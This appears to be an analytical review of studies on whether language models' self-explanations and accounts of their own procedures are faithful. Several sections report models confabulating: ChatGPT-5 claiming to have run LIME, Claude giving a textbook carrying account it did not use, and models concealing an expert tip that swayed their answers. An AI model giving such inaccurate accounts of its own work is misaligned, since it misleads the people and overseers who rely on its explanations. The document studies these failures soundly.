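4. move closer to the original house if it does, and further away if it doesn't;
5. repeat this until it has evaluated at least five houses;
6. choose the closest one that it expects to flip the answer.

This is much closer to a full algorithm than rationale guidance is. It also targets a weakness that Mayne and colleagues found when they read 30 of the model's reasoning traces and saw no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. The model compared distances sensibly, but it reasoned about house prices in general or about some other model's decision boundary.

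With the six steps, validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The gain in validity is about 30 of the 1,600 houses. Two separate samples of that size could easily differ by that much by chance, although a paired test might be more sensitive. Slightly larger edits could also account for some of the gain.

Mayne and colleagues tried 20 rewordings of both the minimal and unconstrained prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, and the results varied only slightly. They didn't repeat this with DeepSeek-R1 70B, so it isn't clear how much rewording alone would have changed that model's validity.

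The steps changed the model's reasoning more than its result. The model now wrote about what its "internal model" would predict, but Mayne and colleagues observed that these predictions were often wrong, though they didn't measure how often. This fits the limit on single-reply procedures, in which the model has to guess results that a program would get from new queries.

Mayne and colleagues judged that the model followed the six steps well, but the trace they reproduce is a poor example. It starts with a 10,000-square-foot house that the model had priced above $1,500,000. The model calculates distances for four possible changes, picks the smallest, a reduction to 9,500 square feet, and predicts that this "would likely" bring the price below the threshold. It makes no prediction for any other house, although the prompt required at least five. It also omits dividing the distances by four,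 which does not affect their order.

(The reply printed under the trace describes a completely different house, of 2,000 square feet. It is identical to the reply in another figure, so it is probably a copying error.)

If many of the traces look like this, the experiment tested a loose imitation of the six steps more than the steps themselves. It is still the cleanest of the three comparisons, and it found little effect. However, it covers only one model and one dataset. The longer prompt also included reminders that this was a "self-modelling task" and that another instance of the model would judge the result, and these might have had their own effect.

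### An experiment with four arms

A better experiment would separate the content of the steps from everything else that comes with a longer prompt. It needs four arms:

| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Elicited | The prompt asks for the smallest edit that would change the answer. |
| Elicited with filler | The prompt adds steps that are as long as the real ones but have no bearing on which edit to choose, such as restating each value and its range. |
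| Instructed | The prompt adds a real procedure, such as the six steps for house prices. |
| Executed | Outside code runs the same procedure and sends each revised input to the model in a new session. |

The difference between the first two arms is the effect of a longer prompt and a longer reply. The difference between the filler and instructed arms is the effect of the steps' content. The difference between the instructed and executed arms shows how much is lost when the model has to carry out the procedure in writing.

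Suppose the elicited edits flip 76% of the answers, the instructed edits 70% and the executed edits 95%. If the filler arm also flips 70%, the content of the procedure didn't lower the score, and almost any additional work would have had the same effect. If the filler arm stays at 76%, the content caused the drop. In both cases, the executed arm shows that the procedure is sound and that the model loses 25 points by guessing or skipping steps.

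Mayne and colleagues already had most of the materials for this experiment. Their table of the model's answers for all 1,600 houses could replace the new sessions, so the executed arm would need no further queries. At step 2, the code would look up the model's real answer in the table instead of asking the model for a prediction. The main addition needed would be the filler arm.

The researcher should first obtain the original answer in a separate query, then give that answer to every arm. Otherwise the prompts might change the decision as well as the explanation, as happened when Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its film ratings. The researcher should also keep the target answer, reply format and edit limit the same in every arm, and run every test of a finished counterfactual in a new session.

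Filler steps aren't perfectly neutral. Restating every value could draw the model's attention to a feature it would otherwise have overlooked, so using two or three unrelated kinds of filler would be sensible. Each of the other prompts should also have several wordings.

The researcher should also check whether the model followed the steps in the instructed arm. If the score doesn't change and the model skipped most of the steps, the experiment hasn't tested the procedure. If the model completed every step but predicted its answers badly, a more detailed prompt is unlikely to help.

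The results for each input matter as much as the totals. If 80 of the 500 inputs flipped only under the eliciting prompt and another 80 only under the instructing prompt, the two flip rates would be identical and McNemar's statistic would be zero, even though the outcome had changed for 160 inputs. Anyone relying on an individual explanation would care which prompt produced it. Some of those outcomes would also change between two wordings of the same eliciting prompt, so the researcher would have to count the changes between wordings too.

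## What do models say when asked which procedure they followed?

Deletion and flip tests score a finished explanation, regardless of how the model produced it. In their preprint, Teofili and colleagues also tried to learn about that process by asking the models to describe it. These descriptions are the preprint's only experimental evidence for the claim that the distinction between eliciting and instructing is "meaningful in practice".

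Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B first judged whether two records matched and gave a feature attribution and a counterfactual. The researchers then asked two follow-up questions in the same conversation, requesting precise, formula-level descriptions of the procedure behind the scores and the strategy behind the counterfactual. Each model gave 20 responses, ten about fictional books and ten about fictional car parts. Another language model, Mistral Nemo, had generated the records because the three models might have seen the public datasets in training. The researchers read and summarized the responses but did not report how many fell into each category.

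### The three accounts

Claude described a rule that scores each attribute, positively if the two records disagree on it and negatively if they agree. The size of the score depends on general knowledge about how well that attribute distinguishes products. Claude said the rule was inspired by LIME but that it had not run the full algorithm. For the counterfactual, it described starting with the highest-scoring attribute on which the records conflict, making the smallest edit that removes the conflict, and stopping as soon as the answer changes. It gave this account for all 20 records.

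ChatGPT-5 most often claimed that it had run LIME, and gave the formulas:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

g(z) = β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ

The first formula gives LIME's weight for an altered version z at distance D from the original pair x, where σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The second is LIME's linear regression, and ChatGPT-5 described its own scores as the coefficients β. For counterfactuals, it described changing one attribute, guided by the scores, and favoring a book's title or plot and a car part's name or part number. In several replies, however, it described the scores as "illustrative placeholders" or as coming from a "rule-based heuristic".

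Llama named a different method from one record to the next, even within the same dataset. The methods it named included the similarity of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning), the overlap in word frequencies, a variant of LIME or SHAP, and a default of zero for every feature. Another was the absolute difference between the two values, |v₁ − v₂|, which makes sense for prices but has no obvious meaning for book titles. Its accounts of the counterfactuals were just as erratic. Some described editing both records at once, some contained wrong field values, and some described changing every conflicting attribute instead of one.

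Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the three models ran a formal explanation algorithm. They are almost certainly right, but the models' own accounts don't establish this, since ChatGPT-5's mostly described running one. The better reason is that LIME needs the model's outputs for many altered inputs, which can't be collected in a single reply.

The same reason supports Claude's denial but not the rest of its account, yet the preprint calls the whole account honest and the most transparent of the three. Claude's description of a comparison rule is more believable than a claim to have fitted a regression, but no one checked whether its scores followed the rule.

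### The published version leaves the experiment out

The peer-reviewed version in the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB) omits the experiment and the sentences that rely on it. The paragraph on eliciting and instructing is otherwise the same, so the published argument depends only on the definition of a self-explanation.

The conclusion also changed. The preprint calls the procedure descriptions a "first qualitative window" on why self-explanations are unreliable. The published version calls the causes an open question and cites only the finding that explanations are sometimes less faithful when the model's answer is wrong.

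The published paper gives no reason for the omission. The experiment may have been cut for space. PVLDB's *Submission Guidelines* limit regular research papers to 12 pages excluding references, and the body of the published paper is exactly 12 pages long. Appendices count towards the limit, so moving the experiment to one wouldn't have helped. The published version also lacks the preprint's table of metric definitions, which is the sort of thing people cut to save space. But a reviewer could equally have objected to the experiment, or the researchers could have had second thoughts. The omission isn't evidence that the reported answers are wrong, though the journal version can't be cited for them.

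### What follows when the accounts disagree

The three models' accounts conflict. If all three models used the same procedure, at least two of the accounts are wrong, and if all the accounts are accurate, the procedures differ. Either way, no one can name a procedure common to the three sets of elicited scores.

This result is useful even if we trust none of the accounts. A 0.7 from Claude and a 0.7 from Llama may not measure the same quantity, so averaging them or applying one cut-off to both would be a mistake. Teofili and colleagues sensibly compare rankings in their main experiments because they expect raw scores to be less stable.

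The preprint also argues from inconsistent accounts that the distinction between eliciting and instructing matters in practice. This is harder to defend because the study includes no instructed explanations. It compares three models under eliciting prompts, but the claim is about one model under two kinds of prompt.

Different procedures can also produce the same result. The invented occlusion run on the Nikon pair ranked both model numbers above both sensors, and someone who followed Claude's comparison rule would probably rank them the same way. A deletion test that removed the top half of the features would then delete the same two values under both methods.

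Neither result could have settled whether the distinction between eliciting and instructing is meaningful. Even if all 60 accounts had described the same comparison rule, a prompt that prescribed occlusion might still have changed the scores.

### A request for formulas invites formulas

The follow-up questions presuppose that the model followed a procedure that can be written as a formula. A more accurate answer might be that the model doesn't know, or that it wrote numbers that seemed about right. ChatGPT-5's remark about placeholders comes close to this, but the question did little to encourage it. LIME is also a well-known method for scoring every feature, so its formulas are a natural continuation to a request for the mathematics behind a table of such scores.

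What models say about themselves can change greatly with the wording of a question. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that one model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies when asked directly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The effect could well be smaller for questions about a scoring method, since consciousness is a much more loaded subject and a model's training may include specific guidance about it. Still, the preprint describes only one way of asking about the procedure, so we can't tell how much of each account came from the question.

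Claude's consistency looks like a point in its favour, but a model could give a consistent account of something that never happened. If Claude has learned a standard answer to questions about attribution scores, it will give that answer every time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a response which is the same in every condition carries no information about the condition. All 20 of Claude's accounts came from essentially the same situation, so a true account of a fixed rule and a stock answer would look identical. (Even taken at face value, 20 out of 20 in a random sample is compatible with exceptions in up to about 14% of cases.)

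To separate the two, a researcher with access to the conversation can replace the scores in Claude's table with random numbers, so that the sensors score 0.9 and the model numbers score 0.1, and then ask the usual question. If Claude again describes its comparison rule, its account doesn't depend on the scores it is supposed to explain. If Claude instead points out that the scores don't fit the rule, or describes a different rule, its account at least depends on the table.

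Reading the table creates a separate problem, because the scores are still in the conversation when the model answers. The model could infer a rule that fits them, as a person could from someone else's scores. That rule might correctly describe the pattern in the scores but have nothing to do with how the model produced them.

An easier precaution is to ask in several ways. Researchers could request formulas in one version, ask "How did you choose these scores?" in another, and add in a third that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If ChatGPT-5 mentioned LIME only when asked for formulas, that would be stronger evidence about the effect of the question's wording than about how the model chose the scores.

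### Is the lack of a procedure a root cause?

The preprint also concludes that models' inability to reliably execute a principled procedure is "a root cause" of unreliable self-explanations in entity resolution, whatever the style of prompt.

The word "inability" goes beyond what the experiment tested. The prompts deliberately left the method open, so the models can't have failed at a principled procedure they were never told to follow. To test whether they can follow one, a researcher would have to tell them to do so and check the steps, which is the kind of instructing experiment the study set out to avoid.

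If the claim were right, models with more coherent accounts should also give more faithful explanations. In the paper's text, Teofili and colleagues say that ChatGPT-5 consistently gives the most trustworthy attributions. But its account contradicted itself, while Claude's was stable, so by their description the ordering is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

Their figures weaken the contrast. Each model has six average faithfulness scores, one for each combination of three prompts and two feature sizes, and ChatGPT-5 scores higher than Claude on only three. That is closer to a tie than to a win for ChatGPT-5, but a tie doesn't support the causal claim either.

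The accounts came from only two of the ten datasets, so those two give the fairest comparison. Each cell is the average of six published faithfulness scores, one for each of three prompts on each dataset. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Account of the scoring | Faithfulness, attributes | Faithfulness, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same comparison rule every time | 0.18 | 0.15 |
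| Llama 3.1 8B | Many different methods | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Mostly LIME, sometimes placeholders | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Claude does best and ChatGPT-5 worst when scored by attribute, but the order reverses when they are scored by word. On the books alone, with the zero-shot prompt and scoring by attribute, Llama does best at 0.24, compared with 0.36 for Claude and 0.43 for ChatGPT-5.

Three models are far too few to establish a pattern or rule one out, and these scores cover every test pair, including those the researchers didn't ask about. Llama's lower accuracy on both datasets also slightly inflates its scores, because its F1 has less room to fall. I wouldn't conclude from the table that coherent accounts are irrelevant, but the preprint's claim needs some sign that they go with faithful scores, and there is none.

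The comparison with post-hoc methods, cited as support in the preprint, has a simpler explanation. CERTA and LEMON follow fixed algorithms, but they also query the model on altered records, so self-explanations' lack of such measurements may matter more than their lack of a fixed procedure. In the published version, the researchers suggest investigating the causes by examining models' internal activity or varying their training data. Either would be a better test than asking the models more questions.

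### Claude's rule applied to the Nikon pair

Claude's account has a great advantage over the others because it is specific enough to test. The preprint reports no comparison between the rule and the scores Claude gave, but the rule's predictions are easy to derive.

In the Nikon pair, the model fields disagree ("Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750"), so they should get positive scores. The sensor fields ("Full-frame CMOS" and "CMOS") also differ as text, so they should get positive scores too. A model number identifies a camera much better than a sensor type does, so the model fields should get larger scores.

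Two details are missing from the rule. It doesn't specify whether "CMOS" counts as disagreeing with "Full-frame CMOS" or merely as a shorter description of the same thing. In the second case, the sensor scores should be negative. The rule also compares whole attributes, although the explanation needs a separate score for each record's value. The natural reading is that both values of an attribute get the same score:

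Model (u) = Model (v) > Sensor (u) = Sensor (v) > 0

The example scores in the paper fit the predicted signs and put both model fields above both sensors, but the values within each attribute aren't equal. These scores are only an illustration, so they aren't evidence for or against Claude. This pair would also be a weak test, because a random ordering of the four values would put both model fields on top one time in six, and anyone who knows about cameras would put them there without following a rule.

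A better test changes the records so that the rule and common sense come apart:

| Pair | Model scores | Sensor scores | Predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original pair | Large, positive | Small, positive | Model first |
| Both sensors read "CMOS" | Large, positive | Small, negative | Model first |
| Both models read "Nikon D850", sensors as in the original | Large, negative | Small, positive | Sensor first |

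For the last pair, the right answer is now presumably "match", and the obvious reason is that the model numbers are the same. Under Claude's rule, that agreement gets the lowest score and the unimportant difference between the sensors gets the highest. If Claude's real scores put the model number first for matching pairs, as a sensible explanation would, Claude isn't following the rule as stated. It might reverse the signs when the answer is "match", but then its account left out a step that affects every match.

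The counterfactual strategy has a similar gap, because it only covers removing a conflict between the records. This works well for the original Nikon pair. The model number is the highest-scoring conflict, so Claude should change "D850" to "D750" and stop if the answer becomes "match". But to turn a match into a non-match, Claude would have to create a conflict, which the strategy doesn't cover. Two identical records, for example, have no conflict to remove.

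### Comparing the rule with the recorded scores

A researcher with Claude's scores for the fictional books and car parts could test the rule on all 480 test pairs in those datasets. The paper doesn't include the scores for individual pairs. As of June 2024, well before the Claude runs, the README of the study's repository, *Code for Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2024), contained no mention of saved scores. The researcher might therefore have to request them from the study's team or generate new ones.

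The researcher should define agreement before looking at any scores, for instance by counting two values as agreeing if they match when capitalization and punctuation are ignored. A program can then label every attribute and predict its sign.

The overall share of correct signs would be misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 attributes disagree and Claude gave all 100 a positive score. The rule would predict 80% of the signs correctly, even though Claude had ignored whether the attributes agreed. Separate figures for disagreements and agreements would show this, because the rule would be right for all 80 disagreements and none of the 20 agreements.

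Testing the order is harder, because the rule leaves the importance of each attribute to "domain knowledge". A researcher who decides the importance after seeing the scores can make almost any ranking fit. To avoid this, the researcher can estimate the order of importance from half of the pairs, use it to predict the rankings in the other half, and measure the agreement with Kendall's tau. Testing on new pairs also addresses the possibility that Claude derived its rule from a particular table, since a rule invented to fit one set of scores may not fit the rest.

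A good fit would still need a baseline, such as how well the same rule predicts the scores of ChatGPT-5 and Llama. If it fits them just as well, Claude has described what sensible scores look like in this task, which an outsider could have done. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter design where the weights behind a model's choices are random, so a model can't guess them from common sense.

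Some published results already bear on Claude's account. If it applied one rule with one order of importance, its ranking for a given pair of records should be nearly the same whichever prompt it received. These are the published tau values for the two datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot vs chain-of-thought | Zero-shot vs in-context | Chain-of-thought vs in-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
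| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| | ChatGPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Car parts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | ChatGPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The model that described its procedure most consistently had the least stable rankings in five of the six comparisons. Llama, which named a new method every few records, ranked the books' attributes much the same way under two different prompts.

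Claude's stated rule is probably at best a rough summary that leaves out much of what decides the ranking. The ten solved examples in the in-context prompt could have overridden its usual rule, and the preprint doesn't say which prompt came before the follow-up questions. But Claude also reversed about three in ten pairs of attributes between the zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, which contain no examples. Ties between the two values of an attribute might account for some of those reversals.

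The signs of Claude's scores also look doubtful. Teofili and colleagues calculate the share of the total attribution score that falls on the edited features, which only makes sense if scores are rarely negative. Suppose Claude treated the Nikon sensors as agreeing and gave the four values scores of 0.6, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.5. The total would be 0.2, so a counterfactual that edited one model field would have a share of 0.6/0.2, or 300%. Claude's published averages by attribute are between 28% and 43%. Averages can hide odd individual values, but these averages are easier to explain if most of Claude's scores were positive, including those for attributes on which the records agreed.

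Claude's counterfactuals don't obviously follow its stated strategy either. If it always edited only the highest-scoring conflict, the edited attribute would nearly always be among the top-scoring ones. But Claude's top-k overlap by attribute is only 0.36 with the zero-shot prompt and about 0.15 with the others. This evidence is weaker than the rankings because the values cover all ten datasets, the paper doesn't give k, the strategy doesn't cover matching pairs, and the paper's text and figure are inconsistent about which model did well on this measure.

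The most direct test would be to give Claude the same records with a new prompt that prescribes the comparison rule it described, in its own words. If Claude's account is true and complete, the instructed scores should be about the same as the elicited ones, because the prompt only prescribes what the model was already doing. If they differ by more than the scores from two eliciting prompts do, the account is false or leaves out something important. Claude's rankings already vary so much that detecting such a difference would require many pairs and several wordings of each prompt. This experiment would also supply the instructed condition that the preprint lacks.

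## How far can a model's account of its own procedure be trusted?

No one has compared Claude's account of its scoring rule with the computation that produced the scores. In other cases, researchers had independent evidence of how a model decided, because they had either traced the computation inside it or trained it to decide in a known way.

### A textbook account of addition

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped how these features influenced one another and the answer.

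The model calculated along two paths at once. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The trace for this longer conversation showed the same two paths as before. The account was right that the model had combined the 6 and the 9, but it described carrying where the model had used the approximate path.

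The researchers attribute this to differences in how models learn to calculate and to explain. A model learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, and these need not match the method of calculation it learns from the same training.

This evidence comes from only one sum, and a trace of this kind captures only part of what a model does. But other work is consistent with this result. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites a finding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm.

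Finding carries inside a model wouldn't be enough to confirm the textbook account either. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of its training. Dalton could tell from the model's internal activity whether a column in a sum received a carry. But when Dalton altered that activity to make the model continue as if the carry had changed, it rarely did. One method produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 problem pairs with the final version of the model, and another never did. The model may not use this information to calculate, or the interventions may have missed how it does.

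Steps written before an answer are different, because the model can use them. The final version of Olmo 3 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning first. When Dalton stopped it from attending to its own statements about carries, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked random statements. An earlier version was similarly sensitive to blocking the carry statements, but writing out its reasoning didn't improve its accuracy nearly as much, so a model can use its written steps without them making its answers much more accurate.

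If the model writes out a prescribed removal loop before it gives the scores, the loop could likewise influence them even if every step is a poor guess, whereas an account given after the scores can't have done so.

People also give plausible but wrong accounts of themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, without knowing what caused it in their case. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites their work as context for judging models' self-reports. Claude's account of addition fits the pattern well, since it is what most people would say.

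### Reporting decision weights

Models do better when asked how much each factor counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and always chose the option with the higher score:

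score = Σ weight × attribute value

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for floor area, and two condos are equal on the other three attributes. Attribute values are scaled from 0 to 1. The first condo, with 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, scores −72 + 20 = −52. The second, with 0.2 and 0.6, scores −16 + 24 = 8, so Macbeth chooses the second.

The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the attribute weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues used each model's answers to new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. It couldn't guess the weights, because they were random, or infer them from its own choices, because those weren't in the conversation.

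They then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested them on new characters, for whom the models had learned no weights and relied on their own assumptions. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those the models used, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Learned weights, before / after training in reporting | Models' own weights, before / after |
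|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.70 |

The correlations for the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' weights, were only 0.10 and −0.01. The best correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80.

These are good results, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 accounts for 55%. Any single reported weight could still be far off.

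The source of the accuracy is also unclear. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning the preferences may have taught the models to describe them too, without any "looking inward". *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly distinguishes stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It discusses models that learned to make risky choices and then described themselves as risk-seeking, and suggests that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

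Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internal workings they could examine. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no one had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't become accurate.

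The difference seems to depend on where a model stores what it has learned. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the accurate version of the 32-billion-parameter model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports improved markedly. The researchers suggest that the information has to be stored before the layers that put it into words.

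They then created 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they measured which parts of the newly learned weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two sets of measurements was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This supports the idea that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the decisions. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a separate process.

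In tests of Gemma 4, a newer family of open models, only the version with 31 billion parameters gave strongly accurate reports. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the internals of closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they can't check that model's account of its scoring rule this way.

### Training models to predict the effects of changes

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions closer to the mechanism. They used interpretability methods to measure facts about a model, then trained a copy of it to state those facts. One task was to describe which inputs activate an internal feature. Another was to predict how the model's answer would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity.

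The remaining task resembles occlusion. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the trained copy had to predict whether the hint changed the answer and what the answer would be. These are the shares of completely correct predictions about Qwen3 8B:

| Model making the predictions | Replaced internal activity | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
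| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the untrained Qwen3 predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. This weakens the case for prompts that prescribe occlusion, because they require this kind of prediction. Training on measured results helped substantially, as it did when other researchers trained models on words selected by occlusion.

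After the same training, Qwen3 predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted Qwen3's. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outsider can't. But internal similarity may matter more than being the same model. When describing Llama 3.1 8B's internal features, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, effectively a tie. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3, and even the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 74.1.

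*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the wider evidence for privileged access mixed. It describes an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments tracked the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they tracked the probabilities other models assigned.

Some apparent successes also have simpler explanations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote a sentence and then seemed to report its own temperature setting accurately. Its reports followed the style of the text, and another model could infer the temperature just as well by reading the same text.

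### Why reading explanations isn't enough

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that transcripts alone can't show whether an explanation used the information behind the answer.

In his experiment, each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was correct. This tip made three small open models give that answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert as a reason at most 6.4% of the time.

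If the explanation doesn't mention the tip, the process that wrote the explanation may never have used the tip, or it may have used the tip without mentioning it, for example to decide which argument to offer. Both would produce the same text. A mention wouldn't settle the matter either, because the tip is still in the prompt and the model could read it there.

To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to intervene inside the model. But even an intervention that changes the explanation may do so for reasons unrelated to the tip. Eftekharizadeh therefore requires a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the tip:

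specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

One test copied internal activity from the model's answering stage into its explaining stage, which changed the measured output by 0.194. Copying activity from a run with a different tip changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from copying in any activity, not from the specific tip. The test therefore gives little evidence that the explanation uses information from the decision.

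In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in a model's internal activity that identified the tipped answer almost perfectly. Altering the activity along this direction affected the explanation stage. He then built a control direction by the same method from scrambled labels. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, which failed his standard that the control's share be reliably below 50%. A random direction with similar geometry would have been too weak a control to expose the problem.

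A fourth model met the standard on one measure, but the real and control interventions altered its activity by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the tip was "not established". The explanations might still have depended on the tip in a way the tests didn't cover.

This is a sensible standard for the claim that an explanation draws on the process behind the answer. Someone who only needs accurate explanations can accept a weaker one. A model whose explanations were accurate but didn't draw on that process would fail the stricter standard and still be useful, although its explanations might stop being accurate if its decisions changed.

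### Training for agreement

Models can also be trained directly to describe themselves accurately. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model describe its behaviour in one conversation and act in another, then rewarded it when the two agreed. This training can produce agreement by changing either the description or the behaviour.

They tested the first option with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The model learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for all of them but saw the probabilities stated for only half. The new training then rewarded it for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. If it produces seven heads and three tails, stating 0.7 gives that sequence a likelihood of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or 0.0022. Stating 0.5 gives 0.5¹⁰, or 0.0010, so it earns a lower reward.

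Pres and colleagues measured the match with R², where 1 is perfect and a negative value means a worse match than giving the average for every coin would produce. For 40 coins whose probabilities the model had never seen, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For ten more coins that they left out of the new training, it reached 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 of a model that had learned from the correct probabilities.

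They also applied the method to rules about refusing requests. Training the descriptions raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to follow the stated rules cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as a form of consistency between what a model says about itself and what it does. On this view, a model that makes up an account of itself counts as faithful if the account happens to be correct. Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction between consistency and faithfulness also applies here.

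If Claude learned to score attributes by the comparison rule it describes, its account would become true, but that would not be evidence that the account was true when Claude first gave it.

### What mattered and how the model computed it

Models' reports of what mattered have better support than their reports of how they computed an answer, partly because different algorithms can produce the same attribute weights. A model might reject condos with high ceilings, then choose the larger of any that remained. Weights of −80 for ceiling height and 40 for area would summarize its choices fairly well, even though the model never added up a score. Plunkett and colleagues asked for weights and supplied the format, so their results don't show that the models knew which kind of procedure they were using.

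Weights are also easier to check than algorithms, because researchers can estimate weights from a model's choices but usually have to trace an algorithm's steps inside the model. Of these studies, only the addition case compares a described algorithm with such a trace, and the description was wrong. The model that scored 64% on replaced internal activity came closest to giving an accurate account of a mechanism, but it predicted the effect of one change at a time and didn't describe a sequence of steps.

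The evidence that models can accurately report their own weights is still modest. Without training in reporting, GPT-4o gave weights that had a correlation of 0.46 with the ones it actually used, and reports from the small models that AlMarri and colleagues tested often didn't match those models' SHAP values.

Claude's account of its attribution scores contains both types of claim. Claude says that attributes count for more when they distinguish products well. This is a claim about what mattered, and it is a reasonable hypothesis to test. Claude also gives a rule for positive and negative scores, which is a claim about the algorithm and so deserves less trust.
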